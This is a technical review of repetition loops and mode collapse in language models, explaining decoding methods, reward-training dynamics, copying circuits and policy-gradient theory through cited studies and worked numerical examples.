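# Repetition and Mode Collapse as Attractors When Language Models Are Trained on Reward

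## Repetition, mode collapse and what makes a state an attractor

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a separate routine picks one. The resulting text can lose variety in two well-known ways. In a repetition loop, the model keeps producing the same tokens or sentences within one output. In mode collapse, the model mostly gives one or a few of the many acceptable answers to a prompt. Researchers associate mode collapse mainly with the later stages of training, especially training on reward, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that it scores higher.

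In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it a passage about a lunar crater and had it always take the most probable next token. After one ordinary sentence, the model fell into a repetition loop, writing "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence back to back; such repeats come to about 0.02% in the articles the model was trained on. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes newer models that still repeat a line until they reach the length limit, sometimes in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

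Mode collapse is harder to see. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving each of four models five near-identical prompts, 1,000 times per prompt. Any one of the stories might pass for competent fiction, but 51.2% feature a lighthouse, 26.5% have a character named Elias, and 88.3% contain at least one of the same eleven words. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Other stories are still possible, however. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems from 16 models, finds the same reliance on stock words and rhymes, along with a long tail of rare, quite different poems.

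Repetition and mode collapse tend to persist once they start, so some researchers call them "attractors". The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes when the same rule is applied to it repeatedly. Whether the term fits depends on which rule and which state are meant.

### Choosing the next token

The model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score z(v), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

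p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens u.

Here τ is the temperature, a setting the user can adjust without changing the model. Suppose only four tokens could follow "The keeper opened the", with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 2 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| letter | 1 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
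| window | 0 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| clock | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The bottom row gives the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which measures how uncertain the choice is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats here, when all four tokens are equally likely. Researchers who study reward training call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or whole answer. Policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in the text the policy produces.

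Raising the temperature is a limited remedy for lost variety. If one of two tokens has a logit 10 higher than the other, its probability is 99.995% at τ = 1 and still 99.3% at τ = 2. A high enough temperature will flatten any distribution, so the web page *Generative AI mode collapse* overstates the case when it calls temperature useless on collapsed models. But a temperature that high also lets in tokens that make no sense. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) notes that softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, so a higher temperature affects every state at once, whereas breaking a loop requires a change in one place.

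The method used to pick the token also matters. Pure sampling draws from the full distribution, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. In the example at τ = 1, it would discard only "clock".

### Feedback while the model writes

While a language model generates text, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed and only the context changes. The model adds each token it chooses to the context, then uses the updated context to compute the probabilities for the next token. This feedback can favour repetition, because a sentence tends to become more probable each time it appears in the context. Xu and colleagues call this effect self-reinforcement.

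A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. A growing text always changes, but its pattern can stay the same if a sentence always leads to another copy of itself. Chen and Wang make this precise. As long as the loop holds, the context after n copies is known in advance, and the chance of one more copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They call a repetition locked when that chance is exactly one. Pure sampling can never lock, since softmax leaves every token some probability. Greedy decoding locks when the loop's next token is the most probable one at every position. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 locks when the model gives the loop's next token a probability of at least 0.9 at every position, because the cutoff then removes every alternative. Lower temperatures make locking easier. At τ = 0.7, applied before the cutoff, a probability of 0.823 is enough.

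A loop can also last a very long time without locking. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each of which continues the loop with probability 0.99. The model then completes another copy about 90% of the time, and the loop runs for about nine more copies on average. If the probability is 0.9999, it runs for about a thousand. Chen and Wang saw this in practice when they asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for structured text such as tables and lists. At a temperature of 0.6 with no cut, nothing can lock, but 53 of 360 outputs still looped until they hit the length limit. With the developers' recommended settings, which include a cut, the figure was 59. The difference between a true fixed point and a very slow exit matters a good deal for the theory, but it hardly matters to a user with a finite token budget.

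For a fixed point or cycle to be an attractor, the process must also return to it from nearby states. If someone inserts a different sentence into a locked loop and the model soon drifts back to the old one, the loop is an attractor. If the model carries on with a new subject instead, the loop was a fixed point that lasted only because nothing had disturbed it. The lock calculation does not distinguish between these cases, because it covers only texts that have never left the loop.

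Evidence that outputs return to an attractor after a disturbance comes from a somewhat different set-up. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. The outputs settled into a cycle of two, each version resembling the one two steps earlier, and switching prompts or models along the way disturbed the cycle only slightly. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses controlled changes to the text to estimate how firmly such a process stays in its basin, the set of states that lead to the same attractor. It also notes that the older studies of repetition did not describe their findings in terms of attractors, although the findings can be read that way.

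### Feedback while the model trains

Reward training changes the policy's weights. The policy produces answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-rated answers more probable. The adjusted policy then produces the next batch without any context from the previous round.

The usual way to make the adjustment is a policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives in a form that amounts to

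∇J = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ].

J is the expected reward, x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and A is the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the policy's average. Training with this formula makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because the expectation is taken over the policy's own samples, training cannot directly reinforce an answer that the policy never produces.

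Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and estimates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

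The reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the starting model, now called the policy, against the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, such as the result of a mathematics problem. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe. In that recipe, a correct answer earns a fixed reward and an incorrect one earns nothing.

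A fixed point of training is a policy that the average update leaves unchanged. The simplest case is a corner, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one choice. Exactly at the corner, every sampled answer is the same, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change, even if the answer is bad. But if a small nudge gives a better answer a probability of 1%, sampling will soon find it, its advantage will be positive, and training will move the policy away from the corner. A corner on a bad answer is therefore a fixed point but not an attractor. A corner on the single best-scoring answer is an attractor, because training returns the policy to it after the same nudge. There is a practical catch, similar to the one with unlocked loops. If the better answer has a probability of one in a billion, no realistic number of samples will find it, and the policy will stay at the bad corner.

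Varied policies can be fixed points too. If a policy spreads its probability over ten correct answers and a checker gives each a reward of 1, the advantages are also zero. The reward doesn't push the policy towards any one answer, but it also doesn't correct the policy if chance tilts it towards one.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that when one answer scores highest, the policy that maximises reward gives that answer all the probability. They call this distribution collapse. A more accurate reward would not prevent it, because a perfect reward can still give one answer the highest score.

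Developers often add two terms to counter this. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of models trained to act over several turns, write the combined objective as

L = E[A] − λ_KL D_KL(π‖π_ref) + λ_H H(π),

where the two λs set the strength of each term. The KL penalty charges the policy for its divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training. For a single choice the divergence is D_KL = Σ π(v) ln(π(v)/π_ref(v)). The entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying uncertain. The two behave differently, as the four-token example shows if its τ = 1 column serves as the reference. A policy that always writes "door" diverges by 0.44 nats and one that always writes "clock" by 3.44, so the KL penalty is lenient towards a collapse onto something the reference model already favoured. Both policies have zero entropy, and the entropy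 bonus treats them alike.

Neither term is always used. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models switch off the KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples.

### Three levels of lost variety

A model's outputs can lose variety within a single output, between answers to the same prompt, or between answers to different prompts. The first kind of loss can be detected from one text. Chen and Wang, for example, count a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the repeats together cover at least 60 tokens.

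Comparisons between answers need many samples. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They measured diversity per input by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores. They measured diversity across inputs by pooling one output from each input and scoring the pool. A model that opens every essay with the same phrase, whatever the subject, scores poorly on diversity across inputs.

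Wang and colleagues connect variety within a prompt and variety between prompts through an identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Z is the model's reasoning and X is the input. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z|X) is the variety that remains once the input is known, and the mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Suppose a model has four stock patterns of reasoning and faces four equally common prompts. If it ties each prompt to its own pattern, H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z) is 1.39 nats. If it picks a pattern at random whatever the prompt, H(Z|X) is 1.39 nats and I(X;Z) is zero. H(Z) is 1.39 nats in both cases. Wang and colleagues call the second case template collapse. Because the reasoning still varies between samples, an engineer who monitored only entropy would not notice that it no longer depends on the input.

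These losses can occur separately. The lighthouse stories are very similar to one another, but none gets stuck repeating a sentence, and a model could in principle fall into a different loop on every attempt. Narrowing between answers can also spread from one question to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left models with fewer distinct answers than the base model gave, even on questions they had not yet solved. It attributes this to narrowing that starts on the questions a model has solved and then carries over to the rest.

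### What might link generation and training

Repetition loops can occur without reward training, since the model that got stuck on the South Crater had been trained only to predict text. It is still unclear whether reward training makes such loops more common or harder to leave, and if so, how.

Reward training may make repetition loops more likely by lowering policy entropy. If entropy falls, the top token gains probability at many positions. Under top-p sampling, once that probability reaches the threshold at a position, no other token can be sampled there, which leaves fewer chances to exit a loop. Generation could also affect training: when sampled answers contain loops and the scorer fails to mark them down, the update makes looping more probable. Alternatively, repetition and mode collapse may only look alike. Both tend to amplify whatever is already probable, but repetition does so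 through the context and mode collapse through the weights, so a remedy for one might do nothing for the other. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to compare the same model before and after reward training, with the same sampling settings, and check whether loops become more frequent as entropy falls.

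## Experiments on repetition with the model's weights held fixed

Much of what researchers know about repetition loops comes from models that had no reward training. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI, continue the opening lines of web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods and compared them with text written by people.

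The methods included greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the ones with the highest total probability, so it usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 12 means a typical probability of about one in twelve.

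| Source of text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, τ = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search looks better than greedy decoding here, but largely because wider beams produce shorter texts, which loop less. The perplexities show that human text is far less probable per token than the loops, so a more thorough search would move further away from human text. This rules out the explanation that both methods loop because they fail to find better, more probable text.

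Pure sampling has the opposite problem, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each have a tiny probability but together come up often enough to derail a text. One sample about stranded whales mentioned a "umidauda", apparently a bird. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, to remove these unlikely tokens while keeping the sensible ones. Always keeping the 40 most likely tokens, for example, works less well, because sometimes hundreds of next tokens are reasonable and sometimes only one is. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cuts work. Discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in the true distribution of language. If p is set too low, however, nucleus sampling behaves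 like greedy decoding and the loops come back.

Holtzman and colleagues guessed that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps departing from the most predictable word. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would fix the problem, and that forecast has held up fairly well. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) compared OPT models of different sizes and found that repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, then more slowly, with substantial repetition remaining at 66 billion. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report that leading chat models now largely avoid loops even under greedy decoding, which they attribute to changes in training. Open reasoning models, however, still loop at low temperatures.

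### Repeating a sentence a hundred times

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase usually became more probable each time it appeared, even if it was made of random tokens. Xu and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with the Wikipedia-trained model that kept repeating text about the South Crater. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They pasted each one into the context 100 times and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in every copy, which let them study sentences the model would never have repeated by itself.

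To see what they compared, take the text "I love oranges. I love". The model gives "oranges" some probability here, and a different one after a bare "I love". Xu and colleagues calculated three figures for each copy:

- the average probability of its tokens;
- the share of its tokens that were more probable than in the first copy;
- the share that were more probable than in the first copy and were also the model's top choice.

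The last figure shows how close greedy decoding is to repeating the sentence.

A single earlier appearance raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three kinds of sentence. With further copies, all three figures rose almost without interruption and then levelled off. The probability of ordinary sentences rose faster than that of random strings and ended closer to 1. Xu and colleagues then divided the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it picks probable sentences to begin with and repetition strengthens those sentences most.

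Xu and colleagues left the deeper cause open, but the softmax function offers a partial explanation for the difference in speed. Suppose one more copy adds 2 to a token's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. This multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. A token that starts at 40% rises to 83%, while a token that starts at 0.1% rises to only 0.7% and needs several more copies to reach a similar probability. The same boost therefore has a visible effect much sooner on a likely sentence. Softmax doesn't explain why the likely sentences also reach a higher ceiling.

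### From one copy to the next

These results suggest a simple model of a loop. Let p(n) be the typical probability of a sentence's tokens when n copies are already in the context. If each copy raises the odds by a constant factor k, and the probability can't exceed a ceiling c, then one formula that fits is

p(n+1) = k c p(n) / (c + (k − 1) p(n)).

This illustrates the shape Xu and colleagues found, and real sentences would need their own values of k and c. The formula has two fixed points, zero and the ceiling c. A fixed point is stable if the map's slope there is between −1 and 1, because small departures then shrink with each step. The slope is k at zero and 1/k at the ceiling. If k is greater than 1, the ceiling is stable and zero is not, so the probability of any sentence that starts above zero climbs toward the ceiling. If k is less than 1, each copy makes the next one less likely and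 the probability falls to zero, and if k equals 1, the probability stays the same.

The table uses k = 3 and c = 0.95. Its last column gives the chance that pure sampling produces another complete copy of a ten-token sentence.

| Copies in context | Token probability, starting at 0.05 | Token probability, starting at 0.40 | Chance of another full copy, starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01% |
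| 1 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 60% |

The high point is stable, meaning that the token probability returns toward it after a small disturbance. If a small change to the context lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.75, the next copy would raise it to 0.87 and the one after that to 0.92. This recovery happens only while the copies continue, and under sampling they may well stop.

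### How sampling leaves a loop

Greedy decoding can get stuck repeating the sentence in the table even at a token probability of 0.4, but sampling repeats it only if it happens to draw every token in turn. After the sentence has appeared once, the chance of an immediate repeat is only 1.4%, so most sampled texts continue differently before the feedback has built up. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because it tends to produce less probable sentences, which are less prone to repetition, and because it sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. One different token can be enough to stop the repetition, because the words that follow no longer match the start of the earlier copies.

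Once the probability has reached its ceiling, the length of the loop depends on how high that ceiling is. If every token continues the loop with probability q, the model writes q/(1 − q) more loop tokens on average before it departs. That is 19 tokens at q = 0.95 and 999 at 0.999, or about 1.5 and 99 further complete copies of a ten-token sentence. A ceiling of 0.95 and one of 0.999 would be hard to tell apart on most graphs, but one produces a stutter and the other fills a page. (Late copies are also cheap under a KL penalty if the reference model has the same habit.)

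A high average token probability can also hide a position where the model is likely to leave the loop. If nine tokens in a repeated sentence are certain and the tenth has a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.95, but the model has a 50% chance of leaving the loop at each repetition. Loops should therefore last longest when no position has a likely alternative token.

Developers can also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Ginart and colleagues describe why two common ways of doing this fail. The repetition penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared, so it can be too weak to stop a loop, and strengthening it makes the model avoid spaces and full stops. The frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, so in a long text it eventually suppresses common words. The model may also repeat one token until the penalty becomes too large, then switch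 to repeating another. Their method penalises repeated sequences within a sliding window, and they report no degenerate loops with it even under greedy decoding.

### Training against repetition

Another approach is to change the weights so that the model is less likely to repeat itself. Unlikelihood training adds a term to the usual objective that lowers the probability of tokens already in the context. A stronger version also has the model write text during training and penalises any repeats. Xu and colleagues compared both versions with their own method, DITTO, using greedy decoding. DITTO trains the model on artificial texts made of one repeated sentence. In terms of the map, it replaces the climb in token probability with a target of p(n+1) = λp(n). With λ = 0.5, a token probability of 0.40 should fall to 0.20 and then 0.10 as the sentence repeats.

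| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% |
| Unlikelihood, stronger version | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% |

When Xu and colleagues again pasted in repeated sentences, their probabilities still climbed in models with unlikelihood training but fell quickly in models trained with DITTO. Yet the stronger unlikelihood method left fewer repeats than DITTO did, so the number of loops evidently depends on how easily they start as well as on how strong the feedback is. However, the stronger method often produced continuations that had little to do with the prompt.

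Training on preferences can also reduce loops, at least when the rejected answers include them. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to transcribe scanned documents, then trained them on pairs of transcriptions in which the rejected one looped. This second step cut the rate of loops by up to 87.6%.

### Likelihood or repetitive data?

Researchers disagree about why language models tend to copy. One early theory treated a language model as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one, and attributed copying to words that many others lead to. Xu and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the tendency, because in such a chain a tenth copy would be no more probable than a second.

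Repetition is more often blamed on the likelihood objective, which trains the model to give a high probability to each next token in human text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that two tokens become more strongly linked each time they occur together in the context, and calls this an inevitable result of maximising likelihood. The argument is that people reuse names and technical terms, so a model predicts their text better if it raises the probability of tokens that have just appeared.

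Li and colleagues attribute repetition to the training data instead. They took text from five sources, including Wikipedia, legal opinions and medical papers, and sorted each collection by how often pairs of adjacent words recurred. They then divided each collection into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, at more than ten times the rate in their training text.

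That is only a correlation, and repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the full collections. Language models predict each token by drawing on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. During training, the researchers hid repeated word sequences from this mechanism 60% of the time, a method they call repetition dropout. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random. The figures are the share of word pairs in the models' greedy output that were repeats.

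| Training text | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

All of these models maximised likelihood, so that objective does not produce severe repetition on all training data. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier remedies worked because they penalised repetition in the data, and one of their experiments gives this some direct support. They took an existing method that scales the training signal for every word already in the context and applied it only to repeated words, which were 19% of the total. The method kept most of its benefit, and it worked less well on a random selection of the same size.

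The result is weaker evidence against the likelihood account than it may appear. Models learn from repetition in the data through likelihood training, so the two explanations describe different parts of one process. Besides cleaning up the data, repetition dropout stops the model from practising attention to earlier copies, and a model that never learned to do this would loop less whatever the cause of looping. Repetition dropout also made prediction worse, raising perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 under random dropout. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of words related to a text's subject, an ordinary model predicted later mentions less well, which suggests that copying helps it predict those words.

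They also found that DITTO reduced repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3% in their own set-up, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen the rate halve. The two teams used different models and prompts, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

Further training can raise or lower repetition. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model repeated 47.8% of word pairs before further training. It repeated 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of short instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54.1% after training on instructions that Li and colleagues built from Wikipedia text. The two datasets differ in more than repetition, but a developer who sees fewer loops after instruction training can't assume the instruction format was the cause.

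### Copying circuits

The model in Xu and colleagues' experiment also became more likely to copy random strings. This is a problem for a simple version of the data account, because nobody repeats random strings in training text. The model must have learned a general way of copying, and interpretability researchers have found a plausible candidate for it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name Michael Jordan to explain how a model repeats earlier text. Suppose the name has appeared once and "Michael" now comes up again. Attention is split among many units called heads. A head in an early layer has marked each token with information about the token before it, so "Jordan" is marked as following "Michael". A later head, called an induction head, uses this mark to find "Jordan" and raises its probability. The same two steps work for any pair of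 tokens, including nonsense. Each extra copy of a sentence gives the induction head another match, which may be why the probability of repeating the sentence keeps rising.

The evidence is best for small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing induction heads from small attention-only models damaged their ability to learn from examples in the context. These heads also appear abruptly during training, at about the time that ability improves. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one theory that loops arise because induction heads dominate the output and leave the other heads little influence.

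Other parts of the model also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) looked for individual neurons that respond to repetition and compared their positions with those of the induction heads. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the positions partly coincided, but the induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and the neurons in the last layer. Two other models showed no strong match. These results would make sense if the heads detect a repeat and later neurons amplify it, but positions alone can't establish that. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) switched on internal features linked to repetition, which made models repeat more. The effect was largest in the smallest model.

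### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

If one copying circuit caused every loop, the model's internal computations should be similar for two loops with the same words. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this in *Repetitions are not all alike* with Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of these prompts led to a loop under greedy decoding. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the looping text, written twice. The model produced the same loop from both prompts, but it was continuing ordinary text in the first case and simply copying in the second.

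The loops after ordinary text had high token probabilities from the first cycle, while the copied loops started with low probabilities that rose quickly once two copies were in the context. Part of this difference comes from how the prompts were selected, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only the ordinary prompts that had already led to loops, and greedy decoding favours probable text.

The attention heads provide better evidence. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but after ordinary text they became fully active only once the context held two copies. A third head supported the loop only after ordinary text, and a fourth only in the copying condition. After ordinary text, many heads supported the loop weakly, while in the copying condition a few supported it strongly and several worked against it. It seems that a loop can start without the copying circuit, which then contributes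 once there is something to copy.

The two kinds of repetition also responded differently to top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several copies of a text, the model kept reproducing that text even at high thresholds. After ordinary text, it often still repeated itself, but the repeated text was different. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* adds that the spontaneous kind emerges very early in training and involves attention that concentrates on tokens with little information, such as line breaks.

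Mahaut and Franzon measured what each head favoured but did not disable heads to see whether the loop stopped, so the heads' causal roles remain uncertain. The two conditions also looked much more alike in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Still, the results make it unlikely that a single map with one value of k describes every loop, and they suggest that a remedy should be tested on both kinds of loop.

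### Loops as a collapse of internal states

A more recent account starts from the movement of the model's internal state and treats the repeated words as a symptom. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, argue that the state of a looping model becomes confined to a small region with few dimensions. (They call this mode collapse, but they mean loss of variety within one output.)

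Du and Tanaka-Ishii illustrate the idea with a point that moves around a plane. At each step a random choice pulls the point left or right, favouring the side where it has spent more time. At a high temperature this bias is weak and the point visits both sides. Below a critical temperature, an early lean to one side strengthens itself and the point stays there. If the simulation shrinks the accumulated bias by one part in 10,000 at every step, the point wanders freely again. They present this as an analogy and do not derive it from the workings of a real model.

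To measure the effect in real models, they used the correlation dimension. They treated the model's list of next-token log-probabilities at each step as a point in space and counted the fraction of pairs of points closer together than a distance ε. If that fraction grows in proportion to ε^d, the dimension is d, which is high for text that keeps producing new situations and very low for a loop. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model without instruction training, continued an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Heidegger. The dimension fell as loops became more common.

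This alone shows little, because repetitive text usually has repeating probabilities. In a more informative second experiment, Du and Tanaka-Ishii adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the entropy of the next token constant. The model still looped below a critical entropy. Even at 2 nats, where exact loops were less common, the dimension fell and the text could start repeating a template, with sentence after sentence beginning "Heidegger argues that Dasein's understanding is shaped by". A text can therefore collapse without its entropy falling to zero.

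Du and Tanaka-Ishii then tried to prevent the collapse by changing the model's internal state. For every token it has read, a model stores a key, which helps later positions find that token, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. The researchers looked for directions in which the stored values barely changed from one token to the next. If the correlation between successive values exceeded 0.8, they weakened that component of the values and left the keys unchanged.

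Weakening persistent internal directions raised the share of outputs that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7, and from 5% to 33% with entropy fixed at 1 nat. Weakening the same number of random directions by the same amount helped less, so the choice of direction matters. This is causal evidence that the persistent directions help sustain the collapse, but it is incomplete. At a temperature of 0.7, 44% of outputs still collapsed, and the figures above come from one prompt and use the correlation dimension itself to measure success. Tests on 60 other articles, at a temperature of 1, showed the same trend.

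The account is more compatible with copying circuits than its presentation suggests, because an induction head that keeps retrieving the same values from successive copies would itself produce a persistent direction. Researchers could test this by disabling the copying heads and checking whether the direction disappears.

It is less clear whether these collapsed states are attractors. Du and Tanaka-Ishii write that attractors are generally not well defined in systems as large and random as language models, so they measure how much of the state space a text visits instead. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* likewise keeps the correlation dimension separate from its definition of a basin. There is a formal result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Some of these models feed their previous estimate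 back in at each round. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) analyses this feedback near a fixed point and traces repetition to one dominant direction. The analysis applies only near that point and rests on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that feedback can cause repetition even when a model does not write one token at a time.

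Du and Tanaka-Ishii also tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both resisted collapse slightly better than the base model. If later training generally made loops easier to enter, they should have resisted it less. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward, because instruction tuning also changes the text a model learns from, a change that made a large difference to Llama 2.

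## Theory of how policy gradients concentrate probability

Theorists often study reward training in a simplified setting without context, called a K-armed bandit after a slot machine with K levers. The policy repeatedly picks one of K options, receives a fixed reward for that option, and adjusts its weights. An option can stand for a single token or a whole answer to one prompt. Repetition loops form in the context while the weights stay fixed, but a bandit has no text to copy from, so any concentration in it must come from the training rule.

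### How fast each logit moves

Give each option a its own adjustable score, or logit, z(a), and let softmax turn the logits into probabilities π(a). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a).

Raising z(a) by a small amount δ raises π(a) by π(a)(1 − π(a))δ and lowers every other probability π(b) by π(a)π(b)δ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) [r(a) − Σ π(b) r(b)] = π(a) A(a),

where A(a) is the option's advantage over the policy's average. If training follows this slope in tiny steps and without sampling error, each logit obeys

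dz(a)/dt = π(a) A(a).

This is the softmax gradient flow. The factor π(a) reflects how often the policy samples the option. An option with 1% probability is rarely sampled, so its logit grows slowly even if its reward is high, while a common option's logit can grow quickly from a small advantage. The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because ln(π(a)/π(b)) = z(a) − z(b).

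### Drawn to the second-best option

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced an example with three options that shows how much this factor can matter. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses the same example to explain why policies get stuck. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst option, and its average reward is 0.149. The last column shows the policy after one step of size 0.4.

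| Option | Reward | Start | Advantage | Probability × advantage | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1% | 0.851 | 0.0085 | 1.02% |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 5% | 0.751 | 0.0376 | 5.16% |
| Worst | 0.1 | 94% | −0.049 | −0.0461 | 93.82% |

The best option has the largest advantage, but the second-best starts with five times its probability, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Both gain probability at the expense of the worst option. As the calculation continues, the second-best option passes 95% within about 150 steps. The best option climbs to about 3%, then falls to a low of about 0.4% around step 2,000. Mei and colleagues report that the policy needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape from the second-best option. If the best option instead starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 iterations.

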